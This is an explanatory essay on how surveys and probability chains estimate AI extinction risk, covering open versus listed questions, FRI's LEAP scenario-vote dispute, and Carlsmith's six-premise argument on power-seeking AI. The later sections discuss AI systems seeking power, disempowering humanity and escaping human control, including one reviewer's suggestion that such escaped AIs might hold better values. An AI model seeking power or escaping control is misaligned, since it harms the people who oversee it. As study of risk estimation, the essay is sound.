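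Polls also ask about different dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean a single death. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves. Such results may help a politician judge whether voters would support regulation, but they should not be converted into a p(doom).

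### When nobody offers the answer

All these questions give people a named danger to rate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and provided a blank box for the answer.

The researchers drew their sample from 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 of these people to take the survey without payment. They received 5,318 completed surveys, analyzed 4,260, and found 3,718 usable answers to the open question.

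O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4% and contrasts it with ESPAI's 15%. Both figures are correct, but the 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, and the 4% includes only those in the final analysis. ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about half of ESPAI's rate.

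The UCL team sorted the answers into 51 categories and allowed up to three categories per answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people, or 3.4%, mentioned existential risk. Even the most common worry was only about three times as frequent. ESPAI's direct questions cover "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and some people who mentioned alignment and control may have had such an outcome in mind. The combined share for the last three rows is at most 8.4%, since one answer could count in several categories. Researchers still sort answers to an open question into categories afterwards, and splitting one worry among three labels makes it look less common.

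Members of the public also rarely mention AI unprompted. In the summer of 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Only 9% named AI, while 25% named cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, although Ord put the risk from asteroids at about one in a million and the risk from AI at one in ten. Perhaps asteroids come to mind more easily because people have seen documentaries about how the dinosaurs died out.

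When YouGov gave the British public a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% chose AI, compared with 9% in Rethink Priorities' survey, which had no list. The effect of the list may be larger than this difference. Rethink Priorities notes that nearly all its respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. A similar question in the United States, from YouGov (2025), asked for "up to three" causes and allowed people to choose none. As a share of all answers, AI made up roughly 3% without a list (9% divided by three) and 8.5% with one (17% divided by two). This comparison is rough because the Rethink Priorities survey and the British YouGov survey took place a year apart and used different samples.

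### How 3% and a 5% median can both be right

In experiments reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981), some people answered an open question and others chose from a list. Americans picked crime from a list of the country's most important problems much more often than they named it in answer to the open question. A list reminds people of things they had forgotten and shows them which kinds of answer count.

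Schuman and Scott (1987) tested an extreme case by listing four problems that people rarely mention, including pollution and the quality of public schools. Only 2.4% of people named any of the four when asked an open question. When the four were listed, 60% chose one of them, even though they could give a different answer.

ESPAI's extinction questions go further than a list by naming a single outcome and asking for its probability, whereas the UCL survey asks for respondents' main worry. Suppose Farah, an AI researcher, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction and is nearly certain that it will flood elections with false information. She might well answer "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "5%" in ESPAI. If every researcher were like Farah, ESPAI's median would be 5% and nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction.

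The reverse is also possible. If 3.4% of researchers were sure that AI would kill everyone and the rest were sure that it wouldn't, extinction would still get 3.4% of mentions, but the median probability would be zero. The share of people who name a danger is therefore very weak evidence of how probable the group thinks it is. Rethink Priorities found a similar contrast among the public. In an earlier survey, its American respondents gave a median probability of 15% for extinction from AI before 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%.

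O'Donovan and colleagues take their result as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but answers to one open-ended question are not enough to show this. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, yet only about 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their worry. Many researchers evidently expect very capable AI but worry more about other things.

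However, the UCL result suggests that the typical AI researcher is not preoccupied with extinction, contrary to the common impression left by ESPAI's median of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that a question about probability reveals little of the diversity among researchers. ESPAI's answers varied widely, mostly from 0% to 70%, but respondents could express disagreement only about a danger that AI Impacts had chosen.

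### Does asking about extinction suggest it?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some questions have respondents assume that HLMI will exist, so that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

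Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the question could still influence people's answers.

The AI Impacts FAQ mostly addresses a related worry, that skeptics like Dietterich don't take the survey. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people left in protest partway through. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. AI Impacts says that even this would have little effect, and a worst-case calculation supports that. Since 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, the objectors would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0% and everyone else resembled the respondents, the mean for the AI-advances question would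 fall from 16.2% to 14.8%, and the median would still be 5%.

Suggestion could still affect the people who stay. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why a list brings out more concern about AI. People may not think of the danger until they see it listed and then find it plausible, or they may already believe in it but fear looking silly. If they fear looking silly, the list makes their answers more honest. If they hadn't thought of the danger, it is less clear which answer is better, because they could form a sensible opinion when asked or make one up to be polite.

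In the XPT, the experts' median estimate for extinction from natural causes was 0.004%, so naming a catastrophe doesn't automatically produce a 5% answer, at least among people who have time to think. AI Impacts could look for subtler effects of suggestion in its existing data, because half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. If suggestion is strong, their later estimates might differ from those of the other half.

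### Severity levels in place of a yes-or-no outcome

Most of these questions ask about one terrible outcome. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked experts to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Their Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own, ran for three rounds in late 2025. The 272 experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 AI risks. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more if organizations and governments took no additional measures.

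"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a risk could qualify without causing any deaths. The financial threshold had been $10 billion until a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The next level down, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level.

Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They also asked the experts to rate each risk assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. They kept that description short because the experts might have anchored on details such as a share of GDP, but they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies as a result.

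Even with such efforts, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks. Some of that may come from partition dependence, since an even split over five levels gives each level 20%. A weight of 0.24 on the even split would reconcile ESPAI's two means. If the experts on this panel gave it the same weight, one who saw no chance of catastrophe would still report 4.8%. Nobody has measured the weight for this panel, but splitting "catastrophic" into two levels for half of the experts would test for partition dependence.

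## A three-scenario scale for the speed of AI progress

The speed of AI progress has no unit like the deaths or dollars that can be used to distinguish "severe" from "catastrophic" harm. FRI therefore wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do in 2030 and called them slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked people what share of an expert panel would later choose each one as the best match for reality. Its first report wrongly presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios.

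### The panel and its schedule

The question comes from LEAP, which FRI started in June 2025 and plans to run monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave included 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters answered the same questions.

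Each wave has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, almost three times as long as ESPAI takes.

FRI invited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. When FRI gave this group less weight to correct for the difference, the results hardly changed.

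### Three descriptions of 2030

The scenarios fill more than two pages of the first survey. These are some of the abilities they describe:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to solar cells or fusion parts, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months, including new cancer cures |
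| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | None that can drive themselves everywhere | Drive anywhere a human driver can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
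| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable at it as a human professional and costs no more. Whether anyone uses AI for it doesn't matter.

The question reads, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" FRI plans to put the choice to the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 and count the votes.

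### Why FRI asked about votes

Sources outside the panel can settle most LEAP questions. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job counts can settle a forecast about employment. But no agency will report whether AI progress was moderate. If AI in 2030 can write prize-worthy novels but still can't load a dishwasher, two people could agree on all the facts and still choose different scenarios.

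FRI could have asked people for their own probabilities and left the answers unscored, as it did in the same wave with the "technological Richter scale". That scale compares AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier inventions, and runs from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. FRI considered the question too subjective to score, so it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations.

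FRI can score forecasts of a future vote once the vote takes place. When a LEAP question calls for a single number, FRI penalizes the square of the error, so panelists minimize their expected penalty by reporting the average of the results they think possible, weighted by probability.

Asking people what others will say can also make answers more honest. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* noted that researchers often use such questions when people might hesitate to give their own view. Karger defended the approach by arguing that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say.

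### Why a share of votes is not a probability

Suppose Goran thinks there is a 30% chance that slow progress will be the best match, a 60% chance for moderate and a 10% chance for rapid. He expects the vote to be nearly unanimous in every case, with 95% choosing the scenario that fits best and 2.5% choosing each of the others. To find the share he should expect for moderate progress, he multiplies the probability of each scenario by the share that "moderate" would get if it came true:

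0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 2.5% + 0.10 × 2.5% = 58%

The same method gives about 30% for slow and 12% for rapid.

Hana is certain that moderate progress will be the best match. But she thinks panelists will disagree about how much novels and dishwashers should count, so she expects a split vote.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goran's probabilities | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Hana's probabilities | 0% | 100% | 0% |
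| Vote shares that both expect | 30% | 58% | 12% |

Goran and Hana give FRI the same answer. Someone who read that answer as a set of probabilities would be nearly right about Goran's views but badly wrong about Hana's, because she sees no chance of rapid progress.

Goran might also skip the calculation and give the most likely result, which is that 95% of panelists choose moderate. Under FRI's scoring, his expected penalty would be 0.34 for that answer and 0.21 for 58%, but few people would work this out in the middle of a survey.

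On average, experts in LEAP expected 23% of the votes to go to rapid progress. To turn this into a probability, we would need to know the share of votes they expected "rapid" to get if it was the best match (a) and if it wasn't (b). If all the experts had the same a and b in mind, their average probability of rapid progress would be (23% − b) / (a − b).

| Votes for "rapid" if it is the best match (a) | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress |
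|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |

LEAP didn't ask for a or b, so the 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI.

### The dispute of November 2025

FRI released its report on November 10, 2025. In the original text, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

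Within days, Bouchard (2025) criticized the question in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. One complaint was that FRI reported the chance of each scenario, when the question was only about which scenario would match best. A report author agreed to add that qualification. Even with it, the 23% for "rapid" would still be presented as a probability, although FRI had asked for a share of votes.

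Bouchard questioned whether people's answers can be read as probabilities, using the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. The true answer will be close to 0% or close to 100%. FRI's method works best in cases like this, because the volcanologists will agree about whether there was an eruption. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore expect, on average, 51% of them to report one. The method fails when the voters are likely to disagree, as they may well do about a scenario that combines developments in novels, cars and dishwashers.

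The report's author still maintained that the results could be interpreted as probabilities of the best match. On November 20, Bouchard offered a better comparison, to an election forecast. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning, since his chance could be 70% or 90%.

Another forum user then raised the argument with FRI, and by December 2 the text had changed. The corrected version reports that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

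The report now matches the question, but we still don't know whether people predicted the panel's vote or gave their own views. The survey's instructions were confusing because respondents were asked how the panel would vote, then told to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views". One superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. In its first three waves, the survey also had a question about AI in schools, which FRI dropped from its analysis because people had understood it in opposite ways.

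On most LEAP questions the public expected less progress than the experts, but it gave rapid progress 26%, while the experts gave it 23%. Confusion might also explain this result. Partition dependence is another possible explanation, because it would pull the public's answers toward an even split of 33% per scenario.

FRI could have asked people for their own probability of each scenario, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later did with closely matching scenarios. The average economist in that study gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for slow. That is about ten points more than the share of votes LEAP's experts expected "slow" to get.

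The two surveys reached different people at different times, so their wording may not explain the gap. An expected split vote can't explain it alone if voters who miss the best match are equally likely to choose either of the other two scenarios. In that case, every share moves toward a third, and an average probability of 38.6% for slow would give an expected share between 33% and 38.6%, well above 28%.

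### No option below "slow"

Bouchard's other main objection was that the scale had no scenario for anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes. That scenario includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do half of all one-day freelance software jobs. Bouchard considered this close to AGI, and noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032. This objection would apply even if FRI had asked for probabilities.

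Calling this scenario "slow" might also raise people's forecasts by suggesting that the survey designers consider that much progress the least anyone should expect. The television scales had a similar effect.

The report's author replied that "best matching" covers the missing cases. If AI stalls completely, "slow" is still the closest of the three, and the author trusted panelists to see this. Adding scenarios would also have made a long question longer. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

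This defense explains where pessimists should put their answers, but it makes "slow" harder to interpret. The 28% may include both votes expected in a world with dishwashing robots and votes expected in one where AI barely improves. In their summary, Murphy and colleagues described slow progress as a "plateau at close-to-current levels", which fits the second world much better than the first.

Another forum user, Benjamin Tereick, argued that the results showed no sign of bias from the wording. Other answers in LEAP give this some support. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, up from 19% when the survey began. The technological Richter scale did offer low options, and experts gave only a 16% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than that of the VCR. People with these views would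 probably rarely have chosen an option below "slow".

However, neither question covers robots, and the Richter scale is about impact on society ten years later. Bouchard also rightly pointed out that answers to a single version of a question can't show how much its wording matters.

The objection has weakened for software since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites a May 2026 test in which a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The median expert expected AI to reach the same success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030. An 80% success rate is a higher standard than the slow scenario's, in which AI can do half of all eight-hour freelance jobs, though freelance jobs are probably messier than test tasks.

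### Testing a fourth category

A split ballot could show whether the missing option mattered. Half of the respondents would get the present three scenarios, and the other half would also get a fourth, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than in 2025. Everyone should give their own probabilities instead of predicting votes, so that the two problems don't get mixed up. The results might look like this:

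| | Little change | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | – | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Four options, if the missing one made no difference | 10% | 18% | 49% | 23% |
| Four options, if it did | 18% | 24% | 40% | 18% |

If the defenders are right, the new option should take its probability only from "slow", because that is where people would otherwise have put it. If the probabilities for moderate and rapid progress also fall, the original scale was pushing people's estimates toward faster progress.

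Partition dependence could produce the same fall, since an even split gives each scenario 33% with three options but 25% with four. To test this, a third group could get four options without a new lowest scenario, for example by dividing "moderate" into two. If the group with the "little change" option gave "rapid" a lower probability than this third group did, the number of options couldn't explain the difference.

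LEAP has enough respondents for such a test. The middle half of experts gave answers from 10% to 30% for rapid progress, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 100 experts in each group, chance alone would typically make the averages differ by up to about two points, so an effect of five or six points should be detectable. The public sample is several times as large and could reveal a smaller effect.

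### What later waves asked

The author who replied to Bouchard said that LEAP would include experiments on framing and that FRI would publish the results. FRI seems not to have repeated the three-scenario question by the spring of 2026. The first question it repeated from the first wave, in April and May of that year, was the technological Richter scale. FRI did ask for dates by which the rapid scenario might arrive, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave that used progress scenarios as assumptions for forecasts of catastrophe.

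The April and May wave also included a clearer question about votes. FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. This answer is a probability, though only of what the panel will say. Goran and Hana would have given different answers to a question in this format. Asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will choose moderate progress, Goran would say 60%, and Hana would say close to 100% if she was confident in her forecast of the vote.

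## A chain of conditional probabilities versus one direct estimate

LEAP's scenarios combine novels, cars and household robots in a single judgment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead split the risk of an AI catastrophe into six smaller judgments. Carlsmith, who worked at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, gave each one a probability and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070.

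### Six premises and their product

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The outcome is an existential catastrophe, which, following Ord, means roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and could happen without extinction.

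| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
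| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true, which is why multiplying them is correct. For three claims A, B and C, the rule is:

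P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The 65% for high-impact failures is therefore the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster in a world where companies have strong reasons to build APS systems and safe ones are much harder to make. The overall chance of reaching that disaster by this route is the product of the probabilities so far, about 14%.

Carlsmith didn't go above 65% because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have good reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. That is still very far from the permanent defeat of humanity, so he gives disempowerment only 40%.

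In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in a short note, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises.

### What ten percentage points do

Adding ten points to any one of the premises raises the product from 5.1% to at most 6.4%. Adding ten points to all of them, with the last one capped at 100%, has a much larger effect:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%

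Taking ten points off each premise gives:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%

The higher total is almost eight times the lower one, yet few people could say confidently whether 40% or 50% better describes their view of how hard alignment will be. Carlsmith could have doubled his own estimate without changing his mind dramatically, by raising his probability for each of the first five premises by between 6 and 12 points.

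Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly, he wrote, on "my mood".

### Why a chain can give too low a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, thinks this method tends to give estimates that are too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he advises people not to use it at all. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles that Donald Trump had to clear to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made his chance of clearing all six 1.6%. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

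Yudkowsky picked this single forecast because it had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often chains fail, but it does show how they can fail. Each hurdle that Trump cleared was evidence of unusual strength, which raised the probability that he would clear the later ones. Silver had probably judged the later hurdles without imagining that Trump had already cleared the earlier ones, according to a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in a reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

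The same mistake could easily affect an estimate of AI risk. Suppose Ines doesn't know whether the world will handle AI competently and thinks the chances are even. If it does, she gives alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment a 10% chance each. If it doesn't, she gives each of them 90%. Seen from today, each premise has a 50% chance, so she might multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and get 12.5%. The correct answer is:

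0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%

Once alignment has proved difficult, Ines should suspect that she lives in the incompetent world and raise her estimate for high-impact failures from 50% to 82%. Few people make adjustments that large in their heads.

People also hesitate to give very high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that giving Trump a 75% chance of the nomination in late March 2016 required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Many careful people would have called those numbers overconfident. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give six certain steps a combined probability of at most 53%, and twenty at most 12%.

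A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power. Carlsmith accepts this, treats the product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. Eli Lifland, who reviewed the argument, estimated a 30% chance that all six premises hold and a 35–40% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

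Carlsmith tested the effect of length by rewriting the argument with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%. If extra steps had been pushing the estimate down, the shorter chain should have given a higher estimate, but it gave a slightly lower one. This is a weak test, though, because Carlsmith had already settled on about 5% and was trying to keep the versions consistent.

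In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that figure "much too low" and put the risk above 77%. One of his objections is that humanity survives only if many things go right. If survival requires six successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is only 26% and the risk is 74%. With this framing, a forecaster who hesitates to give high probabilities will overestimate the risk instead of underestimating it. A long chain therefore lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome it ends in, and the choice of whether it ends in survival or catastrophe can matter more than any single premise.

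### Why a detailed description can give too high a number

Describing a possibility in detail can make it seem likelier. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the rule for someone who knows that either A or B is true:

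P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to give more support to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", though both cover the same deaths. Psychologists call splitting a description into parts like this "unpacking". If people judge the two kinds of homicide separately, the total support is at least as high as for the unpacked description, a refinement that Koehler and colleagues credit to Rottenstreich and Tversky. Unpacking a hypothesis therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

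In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately and gave 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%. In another experiment, Koehler and colleagues gave 115 Stanford students and staff four possible majors for a college student and asked for the probability of each. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 7 people had totals of 100% or less.

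Experts make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living one to ten years and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the average probabilities add up to 164%.

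Medical students who judged a version with only two outcomes gave 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying during it, which adds up to 99%. So asking about an outcome doesn't by itself make people overestimate its probability. They seem to do so when the outcome has several alternatives and the question doesn't clearly specify them.

Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a description of a patient with a headache. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also listed four other possible causes.

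Support theory doesn't apply directly to Carlsmith's chain, because the premises are steps toward one outcome rather than different ways of reaching it. But within a single premise, readers weigh a future that Carlsmith describes over dozens of pages against everything else that might happen. For the disempowerment premise, the alternatives include product recalls, new laws, international agreements and the use of safe AI systems against dangerous ones. Carlsmith discusses several of these, which should reduce the effect on readers' estimates. Readers would probably give lower estimates if the question listed these alternatives one by one, and higher estimates if it listed ways for AI to seize power.

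Carlsmith shares some of this worry and describes the scenario as "a very specific way things could go", the kind that usually turns out wrong. A direct estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a reader can find the same story convincing without noticing how many things have to happen for it to come true. The two errors push estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

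### Superforecasters judge the same premises

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review the argument, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. The 21 reviewers first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The group last updated its forecasts in May 2023.

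| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters as a group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

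(The superforecasters' figures are medians, except for the products.)

In 2023 the group's overall estimate was about five times the product of its median conditional probabilities. That looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, with the chain giving a lower answer than a direct judgment. But in 2022 the product was about three times the overall estimate. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products even when every member's answers are coherent.

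### Why medians can't be multiplied

Three people judge a chain of two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Kira | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Lena | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two median premises gives 25%, but the median of the three products is 9%. Jonas and Kira both think the outcome is unlikely, but they doubt different premises, and the median for each premise is higher than the doubter's estimate. The error can also go the other way. If Jonas had said 80% and 20%, Kira 20% and 80%, and Lena 20% for both, the medians would multiply to 4%, while the median product would be 16%.

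Twenty of the superforecasters gave a number for every premise in 2022. Multiplying each person's answers together and taking the median of the results gives about 0.14%, while multiplying the median answers for each premise gives 0.9%. Many of the twenty had one answer close to zero, but not always on the same premise. One was certain about incentives and alignment difficulty but gave high-impact failures a 0.001% chance, which made the whole product tiny.

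Most of the individual answers don't show whether people's chains disagree with their direct estimates. Eighteen superforecasters gave a single overall number, and for about two-thirds of them it matched the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. These forecasters had probably multiplied rather than made a separate judgment, although the survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether a direct estimate would be different.

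One exception suggests that the fallacy occurred. This superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, though the six answers multiply to only 0.007%. Taken literally, the 6% means that permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI would probably not be a catastrophe. This person more likely estimated the chance of each event as seen from today, without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, multiplying the answers counts the same doubt three times, and the direct 5% better reflects what the person believed.

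The group also estimated the risk directly, giving a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. It put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies a risk of at least 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%. That is twelve times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the chain, but its deadline is 130 years later, and AGI and APS systems are different milestones.

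Good Judgment could have measured the effect of the chain by asking a random half of the superforecasters for an overall estimate before they saw any premises. The other half would have judged the six premises, and the product of each person's six probabilities would have counted as one answer.

### Where people disagree

Separate premises help locate a disagreement, even if nobody trusts the total. Carlsmith's probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 21%, and the superforecasters' 2023 medians multiply to 42%, so the superforecasters thought a world with strong incentives and hard-to-align systems was more likely than Carlsmith did. For the last three premises, the products are 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Multiplying medians can distort the result, but probably not enough to explain a fiftyfold difference. The disagreement is almost entirely about what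 happens after companies can build dangerous systems, especially whether people would contain the failures.

Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. In 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters put the probability that it would be at 95% or more, and eight put it at 20% or less. Some of the low answers may come from misreading the question, but others may be sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the report's earlier reviewers, gave 50%, partly because he thought the values of AI systems that escape human control might turn out better than ours. The first five premises alone give the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity, which is 5.4% for Carlsmith and about 0.5% for the group.

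Open Philanthropy also published twelve other reviews with estimates. The overall figures ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Here are six of the reviewers:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
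| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the individual premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy, which would produce this kind of gap.

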